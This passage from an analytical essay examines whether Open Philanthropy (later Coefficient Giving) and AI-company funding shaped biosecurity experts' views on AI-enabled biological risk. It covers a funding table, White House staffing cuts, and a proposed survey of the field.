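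Montague acknowledged "grants from Open Philanthropy", but that doesn't show that skeptics could get funding as easily as believers. Broad institutional support could have paid for the paper without anyone at Open Philanthropy approving its topic. The paper also doesn't seem to have changed the funder's priorities much. In its 2026 call for proposals, the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, asked for advocacy on synthesis screening, which Montague considered ineffective, and listed intelligence gathering among the areas it was much less likely to fund.

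Other funding records are incomplete, but they show that the skeptics had several sources of support.

| Speaker | Position on AI and biological risk | Known funding |
|---|---|---|
| Montague | Skeptical | Open Philanthropy |
| Lentzos and colleagues | Skeptical | US State Department |
| CSET | Wary of attention to AI alone | Open Philanthropy, from its founding |
| Mauroni | Skeptical | None stated |
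| Olvera | Doubts a large near-term effect | None stated |
| Nabi | Wants more work on AI threats | None stated |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Supports AI-specific safeguards | Open Philanthropy |
| NTI | Supports AI-specific safeguards | Open Philanthropy and others |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Supports AI-specific safeguards | Open Philanthropy |

All three organizations that argued for AI-specific safeguards had received money from Open Philanthropy. The money may have shaped their views, or the funder may have chosen groups that already worried about engineered pathogens. The dates fit the second explanation better. In 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2019), the funder recommended $20.2 million over three years for the center's work on biosecurity and global catastrophic biological risks, including its fellowship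 for emerging leaders. NTI received grants in October 2017 and July 2018 for biosecurity and for its index of countries' preparedness. It later announced another grant along with Jaime Yassif's arrival from Open Philanthropy.

These early grants can't have been payment for an interest in chatbots that did not exist yet. But they made the organizations used to relying on a funder that later became much more worried about AI. Staff could see what the funder now cared about without anyone threatening to withdraw a grant.

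Existential-risk organizations also gave critics a platform. Lentzos was a guest on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in the episode *Filippa Lentzos on Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*. This is only modest evidence of openness to criticism, because an invitation costs much less than a research grant.

Montague and Olvera, the most skeptical authors in the table, are also connected. He helped with her essay and was one of the experts whose estimates she used, so his paper and her interviews are not two independent judgments. By then he had left Johns Hopkins and worked at two other organizations, the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute. His departure is not evidence of retaliation, since people change jobs for many reasons and his other employer from 2023, the Future of Humanity Institute, had closed.

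Money from AI companies raises similar concerns. One online critic asked someone who had accepted OpenAI's money for biosecurity work whether other funders had been available, and warned that journalists could easily portray the recipient as too close to the company. A practitioner whose income depends on a company has a reason to avoid calling its models dangerous and to praise its safeguards. A grant from Coefficient Giving might instead reward people for finding more danger.

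### Whether the older work lost out

At Coefficient Giving, the older biosecurity work does not appear to have lost support overall, since the biosecurity budget grew and most of the example projects in the 2026 call didn't mention AI. Pathogen detection and broad-spectrum drugs are possible exceptions because they fell outside the core of that call. For respirators and clean air, at least, the turn toward AI seems to have strengthened the existing work rather than taken it over.

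The best-documented loss of biosecurity staff happened at the White House and had a different cause. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House biosecurity team had as many as 30 people by the end of Joe Biden's presidency. Staffing cuts early in Donald Trump's second term depleted that expertise. By August 2026 the White House was working to strengthen biological defenses again, as officials increasingly feared that AI would make deadly pathogens easier to create.

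Here, worry about AI helped restore attention that government cuts had taken away, but attention doesn't replace lost expertise. A former White House expert told the newspaper that officials had "kneecapped themselves" and would struggle to make lasting policy. The expert was unnamed and may have had reasons to criticize the administration, but replacing experienced people does take longer than changing a priority.

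### The missing survey

One participant in the 2019 discussion suggested asking leading biosecurity specialists how the new money had changed their field and whether they thought the change was good. Nobody appears to have published such a survey, either then or since the turn toward AI. In the closest survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the risk but not about the field's direction. Their answers don't show whether they approved of the change, because an expert who rated the AI risk as high could still think too much money had gone to it.

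Without a survey, nobody can say whether most practitioners thought the turn toward AI reinforced biosecurity work or captured it, whether people funded by Coefficient Giving hold different views from their colleagues, or whether opinions changed between 2022 and 2026. The 12 anonymous interviews don't settle these questions. Even if 80,000 Hours had chosen the experts at random and all had answered clearly, a result of three out of 12 would be consistent with anywhere from about 5% to 57% of the field.

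A small survey could be useful. Among the roughly 160 people who work full-time on existential biological risk, about 60 replies from a random sample would give a margin of error of around ten percentage points. But most of these people work in the part of the field that the funder dominates, so surveying only them would leave out many of the most likely critics. The survey would also need to include treaty specialists, public health staff, people who had failed to get grants, and people who had left to work on AI.

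The wording of the questions would matter as much as the sample. Respondents could rank their priorities now and as they remember them from 2022, say what they would work on if every topic paid equally well, and report whether they had ever described a project as AI work to get it funded. A large gap between what people work on and what they would choose would be evidence of capture. The answers would also show whether practitioners had changed their minds about AI or had only changed how they described their work in grant applications.
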